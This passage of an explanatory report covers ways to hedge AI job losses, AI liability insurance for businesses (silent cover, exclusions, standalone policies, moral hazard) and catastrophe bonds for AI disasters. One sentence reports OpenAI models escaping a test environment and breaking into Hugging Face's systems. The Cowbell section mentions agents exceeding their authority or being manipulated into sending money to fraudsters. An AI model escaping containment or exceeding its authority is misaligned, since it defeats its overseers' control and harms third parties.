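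Abramowicz suggests making the insurance easier to sell by measuring an occupation's income relative to that of all taxpayers. Some occupations' relative incomes rise when others' fall, so an insurer covering every occupation could predict its total payments fairly well. But if AI lowered pay in most occupations at once, relative incomes would hardly change and the policies would pay almost nothing. Workers would need something like Hanson's contract for that case.

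Abramowicz wants the government to publish income indices by occupation, using tax returns on which people state their occupation. The government could also run a marketplace and subsidise the first buyers for a few years. He considers compulsory cover, perhaps for half of any relative fall in income beyond 20%, but doubts it would be politically possible. He also worries that people forced to buy would choose policies that pay small sums often and little in a disaster. No one has yet offered livelihood insurance to the public.

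### What happened to contracts on home prices

Home prices are the best test of whether people will buy this kind of protection, because Shiller helped set up markets in them. *Derivatives Markets for Home Prices* (Shiller, 2008) describes a poor early record. A London exchange opened a property market in 1991, but it closed within months after traders faked transactions to make it look busy. The Chicago Board of Trade surveyed potential traders in 1993, found people willing to sell contracts but nobody willing to buy, and dropped the idea. In 2004, Goldman Sachs's British contracts were equivalent in total to hedging about 100 houses.

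The Chicago Mercantile Exchange did better with the futures on home-price indices that it launched in 2006. A future is an agreement to trade at a set price on a later date, so a homeowner could sell one and gain if prices fell. The value of open contracts peaked at $109 million in February 2007 and fell to $49 million by that November. American households owned about $20 trillion of property, so the November contracts hedged about $2.45 of every $1 million.

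Inman (2012), a property news service, quotes a specialist in these futures who recalls a flurry of trading at the launch, after which prices "went straight down". Homeowners who had sold futures would have benefited, but trading stayed very limited. By the time Abramowicz wrote, an exchange report showed one open contract for New York and four for Los Angeles.

Shiller's company, MacroMarkets, also sold paired securities resembling Hanson's split. Marginal Revolution's *Derivatives on housing prices* (2004) describes an early plan for pairs in which one security would rise with home prices and the other would rise when they fell. The company launched a pair for oil first. Mankiw (2008) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that in November 2007 the oil "down" share traded at up to 80% more than its assets were worth, while the "up" share traded at 20% less.

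Those two gaps would cancel out if the "up" share had four times the assets of the "down" share, so the pair may well have been priced correctly. But a worker who bought Hanson's certificate would own only one half of a pair, and if they had to sell early, the money they got would depend on the price of that half alone.

*U.S. housing IPO stalls, auction process abandoned* (International Business Times) reports that an attempt to launch the two housing trusts by auction stalled, and quotes one person as saying that people feared "getting involved in something new". The trusts later traded, but McIntyre (2009), in *Case-Shiller ETFs Bite The Dust (UMM, DMM)*, reports that their last day was to be 28 December 2009.

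*Case Studies on the Success or Failure of Futures Contracts* (Till, 2015) finds that a futures market needs commercial hedgers, speculators to trade with them, and public policy that is not too hostile. Each condition would be hard to meet for contracts on AI job losses. Workers need to hedge but have little spare money. Hanson thinks American regulations may prevent anyone from selling them split assets, and that overturning those rules could be most of the work. Investors might sell cover cheaply while they think the job losses are unlikely, which is why Hanson wants to start early, but they could leave the market once the losses looked likely.

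Regret is another obstacle. At a price of $3 for $100 of cover, a worker should expect to get nothing about 97 times in 100, and Abramowicz thinks people dislike buying protection that they will probably wish they hadn't bought. Many also expect the government to help in a crisis. Companies have little reason to spend money changing people's minds, because the contracts are so simple that rivals could copy them and win the customers on price. Abramowicz proposes a temporary subsidy, which would work only if people kept buying after it ended, even when their earlier contracts had paid nothing.

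### Shares in AI companies

Investors can buy AI shares without anyone having to start a new market. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models how much investors would pay for this kind of protection against a "singularity", a sudden jump in AI's abilities that raises total output but reduces the typical investor's share of it. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write all of the paper except the preface and part of an appendix.

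Write η for the growth in output and φ for the fraction of its share of the economy that a household keeps. The household's spending is then multiplied by

φ(1 + η) = 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75

so it falls by 25% even though output rises by half. Meanwhile AI companies' part of all dividends goes from 15% to 32%. Their dividends are multiplied by (0.32 / 0.15) × 1.5, or 3.2, while other companies' dividends are multiplied by only 1.2. With Chen's assumption about how much people dislike risk, an extra dollar is also worth about 3.2 times as much to a household after its spending has fallen. AI shares therefore pay most when money is most useful, and investors bid up their price beforehand.

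| Yearly chance of a singularity | Price of AI shares, in years of dividends | Price of other shares, in years of dividends |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 |

Investors pay for this protection through the high price of AI shares. If a singularity has a 1% chance of happening each year, $20,000 buys AI shares that pay $755 a year in dividends or other shares that pay $1,504. After a singularity, the AI shares would pay about $2,415 a year and the others $1,805. The investor therefore gives up roughly $750 a year before a singularity for an extra $610 a year after it, although the AI shares would also have gained much more in value. Someone who spends $60,000 a year and loses a quarter of it would need about $180,000 of AI shares for the rise in dividends alone to make up the loss.

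These numbers come from a made-up economy, and there is little evidence that real investors think this way. Shares on the technology-heavy NASDAQ exchange have risen about 50% more than the broader S&P 500 since 2015, but Chen accepts that this partly reflects higher earnings. The model also takes the household's loss as given, so it can explain the price of a hedge but not how well a particular portfolio would protect someone.

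Chen mainly argues that investors can't buy the best hedge, because much of the gain from AI may go to founders' stakes, companies that haven't gone public, and companies that don't exist yet. Listed shares are a partial substitute. A reader of Overcoming Bias found that four leading AI funds had done worse than the market, and suggested that the companies that use AI might gain more than those that make it. A broad fund would capture some of both gains. AI shares would be the wrong hedge for a chip engineer or data-centre electrician, because the shares and the job would probably do badly at the same time.

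### Giving workers something to invest

In 2022 about 58% of American families owned shares, mostly through retirement accounts, but the richest 10% of households held nearly 90% of the total value. Gains on $3,000 in a pension fund would replace very little of a worker's lost wages.

These investments may also become harder for workers to build up as they become more valuable. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models an economy in which AI does people's work but is owned like a machine. In the model, workers save from their wages, and owners save from the income on their capital and AI. As AI does more tasks, owners do a larger share of all saving, so workers who wait until their pay falls have less to invest.

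In *Addressing AI-Induced Labor Market Risks Through Enhanced Individual Capital Income* (2025), Greenberg Gelbwaser, Kaplan and Lichtinger propose that governments help households save more. The help would go mainly to people with little capital, especially workers exposed to AI and self-employed people who get little from the welfare system. In countries where households already save a lot, people could withdraw perhaps a third of their savings early, but only after the government announced a serious and lasting rise in unemployment. That rule protects retirement savings, but it also brings back basis risk.

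Anthropic proposes extending the new accounts for American children, first to young adults entering work and workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, and later to everyone of working age. People could use the money for retraining or moving. Some of the funding could be shares in AI companies, which would give workers without savings the hedge that Chen describes. Those shares would probably include Anthropic's own, so the company has an interest in the design. No government has enacted the extension.

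The accounts would do little for someone who lost a job soon, as Anthropic acknowledges. At a 5% yearly return after inflation, a $5,000 deposit would be worth about $5,800 after three years and $13,300 after twenty. Giving $5,000 to each of the 170 million people in the labour force would cost $850 billion. If Hanson's certificates were priced at $3 per $100 of cover, the same $5,000 would buy $167,000 of cover. The certificates would be worth nothing if the event never happened, while the savings would still be in the account. For most people the account looks like the better use of public money, with certificates as a small addition.

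### Hedges for firms

A firm that expects to lose business to AI has more ways to hedge than a worker does, but none may match its particular risk. For example, a translation agency could buy shares in the company whose software its clients are switching to. But if that company is as large as Google, translation is too small a part of its business to affect the share price much.

Put options on the shares of other translation companies would be tied more closely to the agency's own business. A put option is the right to sell shares at a fixed price until a certain date, so it gains value when the share price falls. Suppose the agency makes a profit of $200,000 a year and pays $40,000 for the right to sell $1 million of these shares at 80% of today's price. If the shares lose half their value within the year, the option pays $300,000. If they fall by 15% every year and the agency buys a new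 option each year, none of the options pays anything, and each costs a fifth of the agency's original profit. The agency might also struggle to find a bank that sells options on such small companies.

Other firms would suffer if spending on AI fell. An electrical contractor that wires data centres can ask for cancellation fees, which leave part of the loss with the customer, or buy put options on chipmakers' shares. Lenders have used credit default swaps, which pay if a borrower fails to repay its debts. Trading in swaps on Oracle, a software company that had borrowed heavily to build data centres, grew sharply in late 2025. These swaps are a weak hedge for the contractor because Oracle could cancel projects and still repay its debts. The price of the swaps would probably rise if it cancelled projects, however.

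The price of computing power may become easier to hedge. In 2025 the data company Silicon Data began publishing an index of rental prices for Nvidia's AI chips, and a futures contract tied to such an index lets a data-centre owner fix a rental price in advance. Shiller's experience with home prices suggests that a market needs a good index, but that an index alone is far from enough.

Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, sells something closer to what workers need. In 2025 and 2026 people could buy contracts that paid $1 if the official unemployment rate in a given month was above a set figure. At 5 cents a contract, $10,000 of cover would cost $500. Buyers and sellers pay in full at the start, as they would in Hanson's trust, so there is little risk that either side will fail to pay. But the cover lasts only until that month's figure comes out, and it carries the same basis risk as any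 contract tied to national unemployment.

### Whether workers would get their money

A hedge against machines replacing workers is useful only if machines produce a great deal and people without capital still struggle to buy what they produce. Some readers of Overcoming Bias doubted that workers would need a payout, arguing that machines capable of doing most jobs would make goods so cheap that even charity would cost almost nothing. Others replied that land would still be scarce and that its owners could take much of the income. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) show in *Pricing Transformative AI* that extreme abundance and human extinction have the same effect on asset prices, because an extra dollar is worth nothing in either case.

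In that case somebody would have to enforce the contract. An ordinary insurer might go bankrupt or refuse to pay. Hanson's trust removes most of that danger because it holds the assets from the start, but investors who stood to lose trillions would dispute the statistics. If participation fell to 10.2%, workers would get nothing. The contract would need fixed definitions and a substitute measure in case the government changed its survey.

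A more basic worry is that the owners of the machines might control the government and ignore the workers' claims. One reply on the blog is that owners of capital usually want courts to enforce property rights, and that relying on voters' goodwill is riskier. This is only partly convincing, since enforcing these contracts would take assets from some of those owners. The claims would be safer if tens of millions of voters held them. Hanson also argues for wide coverage in response to the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who objected that mass unemployment would damage society for the insured as well. Hanson replied that the damage would be smaller if more people were insured.

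Taxation seems more likely than outright seizure. In one of Chen's examples, output grows tenfold but households keep so little of it that their spending halves. A 30% tax on the AI owners' consumption, with 27% of the money wasted, would instead raise household spending to 3.5 times its old level. With that tax, uninsured workers would be better off than before without having paid for Hanson's certificates. The certificates would matter most to workers whose government redistributed little. If a government taxed the payouts at the same 30%, a worker with $300,000 of cover would keep $210,000.

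## AI liability insurance for businesses

Insuring a firm against lawsuits over its AI is easier than insuring a worker against losing a job to AI, because a court or settlement determines what the firm owes. Liability insurance pays a firm's legal costs and the damages it owes to others. Many firms may already have this coverage for AI without having asked for it. In 2026, insurers in the United States won permission to remove much of this coverage, and a few companies now sell it separately.

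### Policies that may already cover AI

Insurers wrote most standard business policies before generative AI existed, so the policies neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI losses. The industry calls this "silent AI". If a firm's policy covers injuries to the public and its chatbot's bad advice injures someone, the insurer may have to pay, even though it didn't consider chatbots when setting the premium. Risk & Insurance's *AI Risk Is Here — and Insurers Are Learning to Write the Rules* (2026) explains that a court might interpret the silence in the policyholder's favour.

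Several kinds of policy could respond:

| Policy | What it usually covers | An AI loss it might cover |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injury, property damage, and "advertising injury" such as defamation | A chatbot's dangerous advice injures a customer |
| Technology errors and omissions | Clients' financial losses from a technology supplier's mistakes | A software company's AI sends out wrong invoices for a client |
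| Cyber | Hacking, data theft and some fraud | A criminal uses a faked voice to trick staff into making a payment |
| Directors' and officers' | Lawsuits against a company's leaders | Shareholders sue over exaggerated claims about the company's AI |
| Employment practices | Claims by staff and job applicants | A screening tool rejects older applicants |
| Product liability | Harm from the firm's products | Software steers a vehicle into a wall |

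Which policy covers an AI-related claim depends mainly on how the claimant frames the complaint. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, a law firm's guide for policyholders, describes how the same AI system can lead to different claims. If a hiring tool favours men, rejected applicants may sue for discrimination, which falls under the employment practices policy, while shareholders may sue the directors for hiding the problem. Insurers are now narrowing each type of policy separately, so a claim can end up covered by none of them.

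Policies that don't mention AI also leave gaps. A study by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, summarised in Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026), found that cyber policies typically don't cover defamation or financial losses caused by hallucinations, which are false statements that an AI system presents confidently. Technology errors and omissions policies might, but insurers design them for companies that supply AI tools, not for the shops and banks that use them.

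Old policy definitions can also leave gaps in coverage. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, says security chiefs were then advised to check how their policies define a "user". If the word means an employee or a contractor, the policy may not cover damage by a rogue AI agent.

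Nobody knows how much silent cover exists, meaning cover for AI losses under policies that never mention AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that such policies hold more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents. The lead author and several others work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells AI insurance, and some co-authors work for insurers, the broker Aon, Anthropic and OpenAI. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a study for the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, surveyed 600 people who decide on their companies' insurance. More than 60% of the medium-sized and large firms believed that their policies already covered generative AI.

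### How insurers began to exclude AI

An exclusion is a clause that removes a kind of loss from a policy. Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) gives Verisk's description of them:

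| Form | Cover it changes | Losses it removes if they arise from generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Injury and property damage |

Verisk's new general liability exclusions define generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, such as text, images or code, according to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, written for insurance agents. That definition includes both tools that draft emails and AI agents that move money. By July 2026, Verisk was also drafting exclusions specifically for AI agents.

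W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, went further in 2025 with what it calls an absolute exclusion. It applies to directors' and officers', errors and omissions, and fiduciary policies, and removes cover for claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI by anyone. It also applies when a firm fails to notice that someone else's material came from AI. Because an allegation is enough, a furniture maker sued by a shareholder over false accounts could lose its cover if the shareholder also alleged that the finance team had used AI.

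The Information, a technology news site, reported in April 2026 that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage. According to CSIS, over 60 insurers filed such requests in 2026. The 80% figure does not measure how many policies now contain an exclusion. AIG, for example, filed a request but said it had no current plans to use the clause. In July, a Verisk executive who had helped write the three forms did not know how many insurers were adopting them. The co-founder of Testudo, which sells separate AI policies, had predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt them immediately, but his company gains if they do. An insurer that excludes AI may lose customers to one that doesn't.

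Rising litigation gives insurers a reason for caution. Gallagher Re and Testudo counted more than 700 US lawsuits over generative AI from 2020 to 2025, and the total grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. But that growth started from a small base, and the count includes patent and copyright disputes over how companies build AI systems, which a shop with a chatbot is unlikely to face.

A chart in the Geneva Association study also makes insurers' retreat from AI risks look larger than it is. It sets 14 kinds of AI loss against eight kinds of policy, and CSIS counts 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. But the chart adapts work that Aon published in 2023, before Verisk wrote its AI exclusion forms, and many of the gaps have nothing to do with AI. A directors' and officers' policy, for example, would not pay for a product recall whatever caused it.

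Most companies adopted generative AI without clear insurance cover, and Big "I" cites a survey by the consultancy Bain in which 95% of American companies used it. CSIS warns that many American businesses are effectively forbidden from doing what they cannot insure, which is probably too strong for AI. However, Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders admitted to delaying AI projects because they worried about mistakes.

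### A chatbot's advice to a customer

Suppose a hardware shop puts a chatbot on its website, using a model rented from OpenAI. A customer asks how to clear a drain, and the chatbot recommends mixing two cleaners that the customer already has at home. The mixture gives off a toxic gas that puts the customer in hospital, and the customer sues. The shop spends $60,000 on lawyers and settles for $180,000. Its general liability policy has a $1 million limit and a $5,000 deductible, the part of a loss that the policyholder pays.

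| The shop's general liability policy | Insurer pays | Shop pays |
|---|---|---|
| No AI exclusion | $235,000 | $5,000 |
| With CG 40 48 | $235,000 | $5,000 |
| With CG 40 47 | $0 | $240,000 |

CG 40 48 makes no difference here because it does not affect cover for bodily injury. CG 35 08 makes no difference either, because it concerns a firm's own products and finished work, and the shop did not sell the cleaners. Under CG 40 47, however, the shop loses cover for both the settlement and its legal costs. If an employee had given the same advice from memory, the insurer would have paid under all three endorsements. If the employee had copied the advice from ChatGPT, the shop and the insurer would probably argue over whether the injury arose from generative AI.

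The shop could try to recover the money from OpenAI, but OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A shop that spends $500 a month on the service could recover at most $6,000. Other model companies have similar terms. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google do protect business customers against claims that their models infringed someone's intellectual property.

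False advice more often costs a customer money than injures anyone. Air Canada had to honour a refund policy that its chatbot had made up, which cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars. General liability insurance would not have covered that loss, even without an AI exclusion, because it involved no injury or property damage. An errors and omissions policy might have covered it, but the sum is smaller than most deductibles.

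When a chatbot makes the same mistake with many customers, the payout can depend on whether the insurer counts one loss or many. Suppose the shop's chatbot promises 2,000 customers an $800 refund they were not due, for a total of $1.6 million, and the shop's errors and omissions policy has a $1 million limit and a $5,000 deductible. If the insurer counts 2,000 separate losses, each is below the deductible and the insurer pays nothing. If it counts one loss, it pays the full $1 million and the shop pays the other $600,000. The policy's aggregation clause determines how the losses are counted, so it could matter more to the shop than an AI exclusion. Trout and colleagues urge insurers to specify in advance what links several AI claims into one.

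### The separate policies

Businesses that want definite cover for AI risks can buy a policy that explicitly includes them. The table gives the terms of six products as of early December 2026, with dashes for details that are not widely known.

| Product | Status | What sets off a payment | Highest limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's aiSure | On sale since 2018 | The AI performs worse than an agreed level | — |
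| Armilla | On sale since 2025 | Legal costs and damages when an AI system performs badly or breaks regulations | $25 million |
| Testudo | On sale since January 2026 | A claim against the firm over generative AI | — |
| AIUC | On sale | — | $50 million |
| HSB's AI general liability | On sale by May 2026 | — | — |
| Cowbell's AI liability | Announced in November 2026, on sale from 1 January 2027 | An "AI Incident" | — |

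Most prices are private. Munich Re bases the price of aiSure on the error rate its experts find when they examine the AI system, so a more accurate system costs less to insure. Trout and colleagues, some of whom sell these policies, call the new products expensive, scarce and often narrow in coverage.

Munich Re's aiSure policy comes closest to a guarantee. Suppose a bank uses AI to read loan documents, and Munich Re agrees that the system should misread no more than 2% of them. If it misreads 5% of a million documents, it makes 30,000 more mistakes than agreed. At $10 each to correct, those mistakes cost the bank $300,000, which the policy could pay without a lawsuit or proof of fault. The Geneva Association compares this to a parametric trigger, and it has the same weakness, basis risk, which means the payout may not match the loss. If the system misread only 1% of documents but one of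 those mistakes led to a bad $5 million loan, the bank would get nothing.

Armilla, backed by the insurers Chaucer and Axis Capital, requires repeated assessments of the quality of a customer's AI, while Testudo promised insurance agents that it would not carry out lengthy audits. Testudo's policy is "claims-made", meaning it covers claims made while the policy is in force. A customer who drops the policy in December and is sued in January over answers its chatbot gave in November would normally have no cover.

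Testudo insures firms that use other companies' AI, but does not yet insure AI developers or firms that customise a model into their own product. AXA XL added generative AI to its cyber insurance in 2024, but the extra cover is for companies that build or run their own models and may not help a firm that only uses ChatGPT.

Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes a policy for small and medium-sized businesses that use AI agents to act for them, such as by making payments or answering customers. An "AI Incident" includes an agent exceeding its authority, leaking data or producing inaccurate output. The policy may cover claims against the firm and its own losses, including money that a manipulated agent sends to a fraudster or usage charges from an agent stuck in a loop. Because AI systems produce inaccurate output every day, the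 deductible and the policy's conditions will determine much of what Cowbell pays.

HSB, part of Munich Re, defines AI as "any statistical model, which produces an output or takes an autonomous action". This broad definition favours the buyer in a policy that covers AI, but in an exclusion it would remove cover for ordinary forecasting software.

A firm also has to check who is responsible for the underlying model. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses that start with a failure of the model itself, since one failure could hit thousands of customers at once. This makes sense for the insurer, but it could remove the cover the hardware shop most needs, because the dangerous advice may well have come from the rented model. The shop could argue that its own settings were at fault, and the insurer would often be unable to tell without detailed records of the chatbot's inputs and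 outputs.

Separate AI policies may not become the norm. CFC, a specialist insurer, added explicit AI cover to seven of its ordinary products in June 2026, and the Geneva Association considers it too early to say which approach will prevail.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic can insure

Companies that make AI models face far larger claims than their customers do. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged through Aon up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. OpenAI faces lawsuits from *The New York Times*, from authors, and from the parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT.

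Anthropic is paying a $1.5 billion copyright settlement out of its own funds. CSIS gives no figure for Anthropic's insurance but reports that the company has considered using investors' money for future settlements. A $1.5 billion settlement would be five times OpenAI's reported coverage and 30 times the largest policy that AIUC sells.

Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its own parent. Big technology companies already use captives, which can spread the cost of claims over several years and buy reinsurance (insurance for insurers). But the parent's shareholders still bear any loss the captive keeps.

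Insurers are reluctant partly because of the kinds of claims involved. Liability insurance works best for accidents, but training a model on books without permission is a deliberate choice whose legality a court decides later. Wrongful death claims look more like the accidents insurers know, but they may be much harder to predict, and Trout and colleagues expect that each could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars.

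### Berliner's nine criteria

The standard test of whether a risk is insurable is a set of nine criteria published in 1982 by Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re. Jia and colleagues rated generative AI green, yellow or red on each criterion, with red meaning that the risk breaks the rules of traditional insurance.

CSIS reports the result inconsistently. Its main text rates maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry as red, five other criteria as yellow and one as green. Its list of key judgments replaces average loss with loss frequency and counts six criteria under strain. The Geneva Association's own summary supports the main text, since it names maximum loss, average loss and information asymmetry as the problems that stand out. The full study also projects that there will be enough claims in the medium term to estimate how often losses occur.

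| Criterion | What an insurer needs | Assessment for generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that happen by chance | Hard to judge without systematic testing |
| Maximum possible loss | A worst case it can survive | **Red:** faulty AI-written code could disrupt services on a large scale |
| Average loss | A moderate, predictable amount | **Red:** fines and damage to reputation can be very large |
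| Loss frequency | Enough claims to estimate the risk | Little data so far |
| Information | Knowing roughly as much as the customer | **Red:** insurers struggle to check how firms manage AI |
| Premiums | A price that covers losses and is still affordable | Uncertainty may price out small firms |
| Coverage limits | Limits high enough to be useful | Insurers hesitate to offer high ones |
| Public policy | Acceptance by society | Harmful or biased content may put policymakers off |
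| Law | Clear and permissive rules | Copyright, liability and AI laws are still changing |

The Geneva Association admits that the ratings are subjective. The list of criteria also varies, since *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) counts eight of Berliner's criteria and condenses them into six.

CSIS's red mark for average loss is the least well supported of the three. CSIS defends it by comparing Air Canada's $812 loss with a $25 million fraud against the engineering firm Arup, a $110 million defamation claim against Google and Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. These cases have little in common. Criminals defrauded Arup with a faked video of its executives, so Arup's own AI did not fail, and the claim against Google is not yet a loss. An insurer that covered only shops' chatbots would face a much narrower range of losses.

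It could also estimate its losses before any claims arrived. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, points out that testers can attack a live AI system cheaply to see how it fails, which nobody could do with the first nuclear power stations. Suppose the shop's chatbot has 300,000 conversations a year, and tests find a harmful false statement in one of every 1,000. If one in 50 of those statements leads to a claim, and a claim costs $10,000 on average, the expected loss is

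300,000 × 0.001 × 0.02 × $10,000 = $60,000 a year

The calculation is simple, but its inputs change quickly. If the shop moves its telephone service to the chatbot in March and conversations quadruple, the expected loss rises to $240,000 while the yearly premium stays the same. Trout and colleagues therefore want premiums to depend on how much a firm uses AI, as some car insurance premiums depend on how far people drive. They estimate that from 2023 to 2025 reported AI incidents roughly doubled each year while usage grew about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by some 80% over the period. The data are limited, though, and the largest losses seem to be getting larger.

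Information asymmetry is the hardest problem to solve because it affects all the others. In 2025, the Lloyd's Market Association, a trade body for insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, surveyed 144 of its members. Most of the answers rested on opinion rather than data, since insurers seldom ask how customers use AI. Nearly half thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey by the consultancy Deloitte, only one in five businesses reported mature controls for autonomous agents. The surveys asked different questions of different people, but the gap is large enough to suggest that insurers are too confident.

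### Keeping insured firms careful

How much moral hazard a liability policy creates depends on its terms. Suppose a filter that blocks unsafe advice costs the hardware shop $20,000 a year and would cut its claims from six a year to one, saving $50,000 in all. Whether the shop buys the filter depends on how much of the saving it keeps:

| Insurance | Yearly saving to the shop | Worth paying $20,000? |
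|---|---|---|
| None | $50,000 | Yes |
| Full cover at a fixed premium | $0 | No |
| $2,000 deductible on each claim | $10,000 | No |
| $5,000 deductible on each claim | $25,000 | Yes |
| $2,000 deductible, and $15,000 off the premium with a filter | $25,000 | Yes |

A business would have more reason to be careful if its insurer raised the premium after a year of heavy claims. The risk of bad publicity would also encourage care, since few policies fully cover the resulting losses.

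Deductibles do much less to encourage precautions against rare, very large losses. If an AI agent has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $20 million of damage, the expected loss is $20,000 a year, but a firm with a $5,000 deductible bears only $5 of that. The insurer therefore has to check the firm's precautions itself. The Geneva Association suggests that policies require audits, outside certification, reports and limits on how the firm uses AI.

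Trout and colleagues compare four standards for certification, which differ most clearly in how they treat hallucinations. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, does not mention them and has organisations define their own ways of testing a system. The risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) mentions them and recommends safeguards, but it is voluntary. STAR for AI, from the Cloud Security Alliance, has a general rule on checking output. AIUC-1, which AIUC publishes, requires specific safeguards, such as filters that check an answer against its sources, and a system must pass outside tests every quarter.

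AIUC-1 is the most useful of the four for an insurer because it tests how the system performs and is updated every three months. This comparison comes partly from AIUC employees, who disclose the conflict of interest and list the standard's drawbacks, such as the burden on firms. AIUC also sells the insurance, so it has a reason to keep the tests strict, because it pays if certified systems fail. But strict tests put customers off, which also gives it a reason to make them easier. The standard dates only from 2025, so there is not yet enough claims data to tell whether certified firms cause less harm.

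A certificate will rarely decide a lawsuit, because American courts ask whether a firm took reasonable precautions in the particular case. They refer to NIST's cybersecurity framework more often than to ISO's. The test records behind a certificate could still help the firm show that it was careful.

Exclusions remove the moral hazard that insurance creates, because the business bears its own losses. A shop with no cover for its chatbot has good reason to check the chatbot's answers. That incentive stops growing once the possible damages exceed the shop's assets, because the shop cannot lose more than it owns, and injured customers are not paid the rest.

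### What cyber insurers did about security

CSIS and Trout both hope that insurers will act as private safety regulators as well as pay claims, by refusing to cover firms that take too little care or by charging them more. Trout works for AIUC, although he finished the research before joining it.

Insurers have helped improve safety in other fields. American property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment that was causing fires, and its mark became nearly a requirement for getting insurance. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers and American anaesthetists set up a project to pool claims and find out what had harmed patients. Doctors who adopted the resulting practices paid 15–25% less for insurance. Trout and colleagues report that deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. They credit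 the project as a major cause, although better equipment and drugs must also have helped.

Trout argues that insurance makes firms safer when they would otherwise take too little care. A homeowner who fits a fire-resistant roof also protects the neighbours, but gets nothing for protecting them. An insurer that covers the whole street gains from every such roof, so it has a reason to pay for some of them. Trout thinks AI companies also take too little care, because they are racing one another and would go bankrupt in a disaster before paying for all the damage.

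Cyber insurance is the closest comparison for AI insurance, and its record is poor. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose 2025 study CSIS summarises, conclude that cyber insurers largely failed as regulators. They competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow security requirements, and routinely repaid ransoms, which arguably helped to finance further attacks. Trout also concedes the sceptics' point that, after some break-ins, lawyers supplied by insurers stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, because a written account might help someone sue it. This reduced the company's legal risk but made another hack more likely.

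Cyber insurers agreed on minimum requirements, such as a second proof of identity at login, only after ransomware attacks drove up their losses and premiums in 2020 and 2021. Some now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* cites research by Talesh that describes cyber insurers as regulators in practice, because their conditions become the standards that firms follow. But the first cyber policies date from the late 1990s, so insurers took about 20 years to insist on basic precautions.

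Trout and colleagues report that businesses with cyber insurance recover only 28% of their losses in an average breach. Cyber insurance is still profitable, so AI liability insurance could also be profitable without making AI much safer.

AI is in some ways easier than cybersecurity for insurers to regulate. Insurers can test a chatbot before they insure it, and they have less reason to keep a record of its false answers secret, because it would help criminals much less than a record of security holes. But insurers are already competing to demand less of customers, as they did in cyber insurance. Testudo advertises that it doesn't require long audits, and any insurer that demands quarterly tests risks losing customers to one that doesn't. Insurers will probably still make ordinary chatbots and agents somewhat safer, as they eventually did with passwords.

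Insurers are much less likely to restrain the companies that build the most powerful models. Those companies hold little insurance relative to their risks, so threatening to withdraw coverage gives insurers little influence over them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), the longer paper behind Trout's argument, considers making insurance compulsory with limits of about $100 million. It warns that insurers would almost certainly exclude catastrophes if the law allowed it, and these are the risks AI companies have the least incentive to guard against.

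Supporters and sceptics agree that someone should collect data on AI failures. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to make standardised reporting compulsory, CSIS proposes a national database at NIST, and Trout and colleagues want insurers to pool their own records without waiting for the government. Cyber insurers took until 2021 to set up a shared data company.

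## Catastrophe bonds for AI disasters

The largest AI liability policy on sale pays at most $50 million, and insurers tend to exclude the disasters that would cost far more. Property insurers had a similar shortage of capital after Hurricane Andrew in 1992, and some responded by selling catastrophe bonds to investors. These bonds pay high interest, but investors lose their money if a defined disaster happens. By the end of 2025 investors held roughly $60 billion of them, mostly covering hurricanes and earthquakes.

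As of early December 2026, no one was known to have sold a catastrophe bond for AI. There are two detailed proposals, and the small market for bonds against cyberattacks gives some idea of what AI bonds would cost.

### How a catastrophe bond works

Beazley, a London insurer, sells cyber policies to many firms, and one piece of malicious software could hit a large number of them at once. In late 2025 it bought protection against such an event from investors. Artemis' *Beazley secures the biggest cyber cat bond so far* reports the terms. Beazley is the sponsor, the party that wants cover. PoleStar Re, a special company in Bermuda, issues the bonds and holds the money. Investors paid $300 million for three classes of notes, including $60 million for the riskiest.

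The special company keeps that $60 million as collateral, usually in a safe investment such as a fund of US Treasury bills. Four catastrophe bonds got into trouble in 2008 when Lehman Brothers, which had guaranteed the return on their collateral, went bankrupt. Since then, sponsors have mostly chosen simpler collateral.

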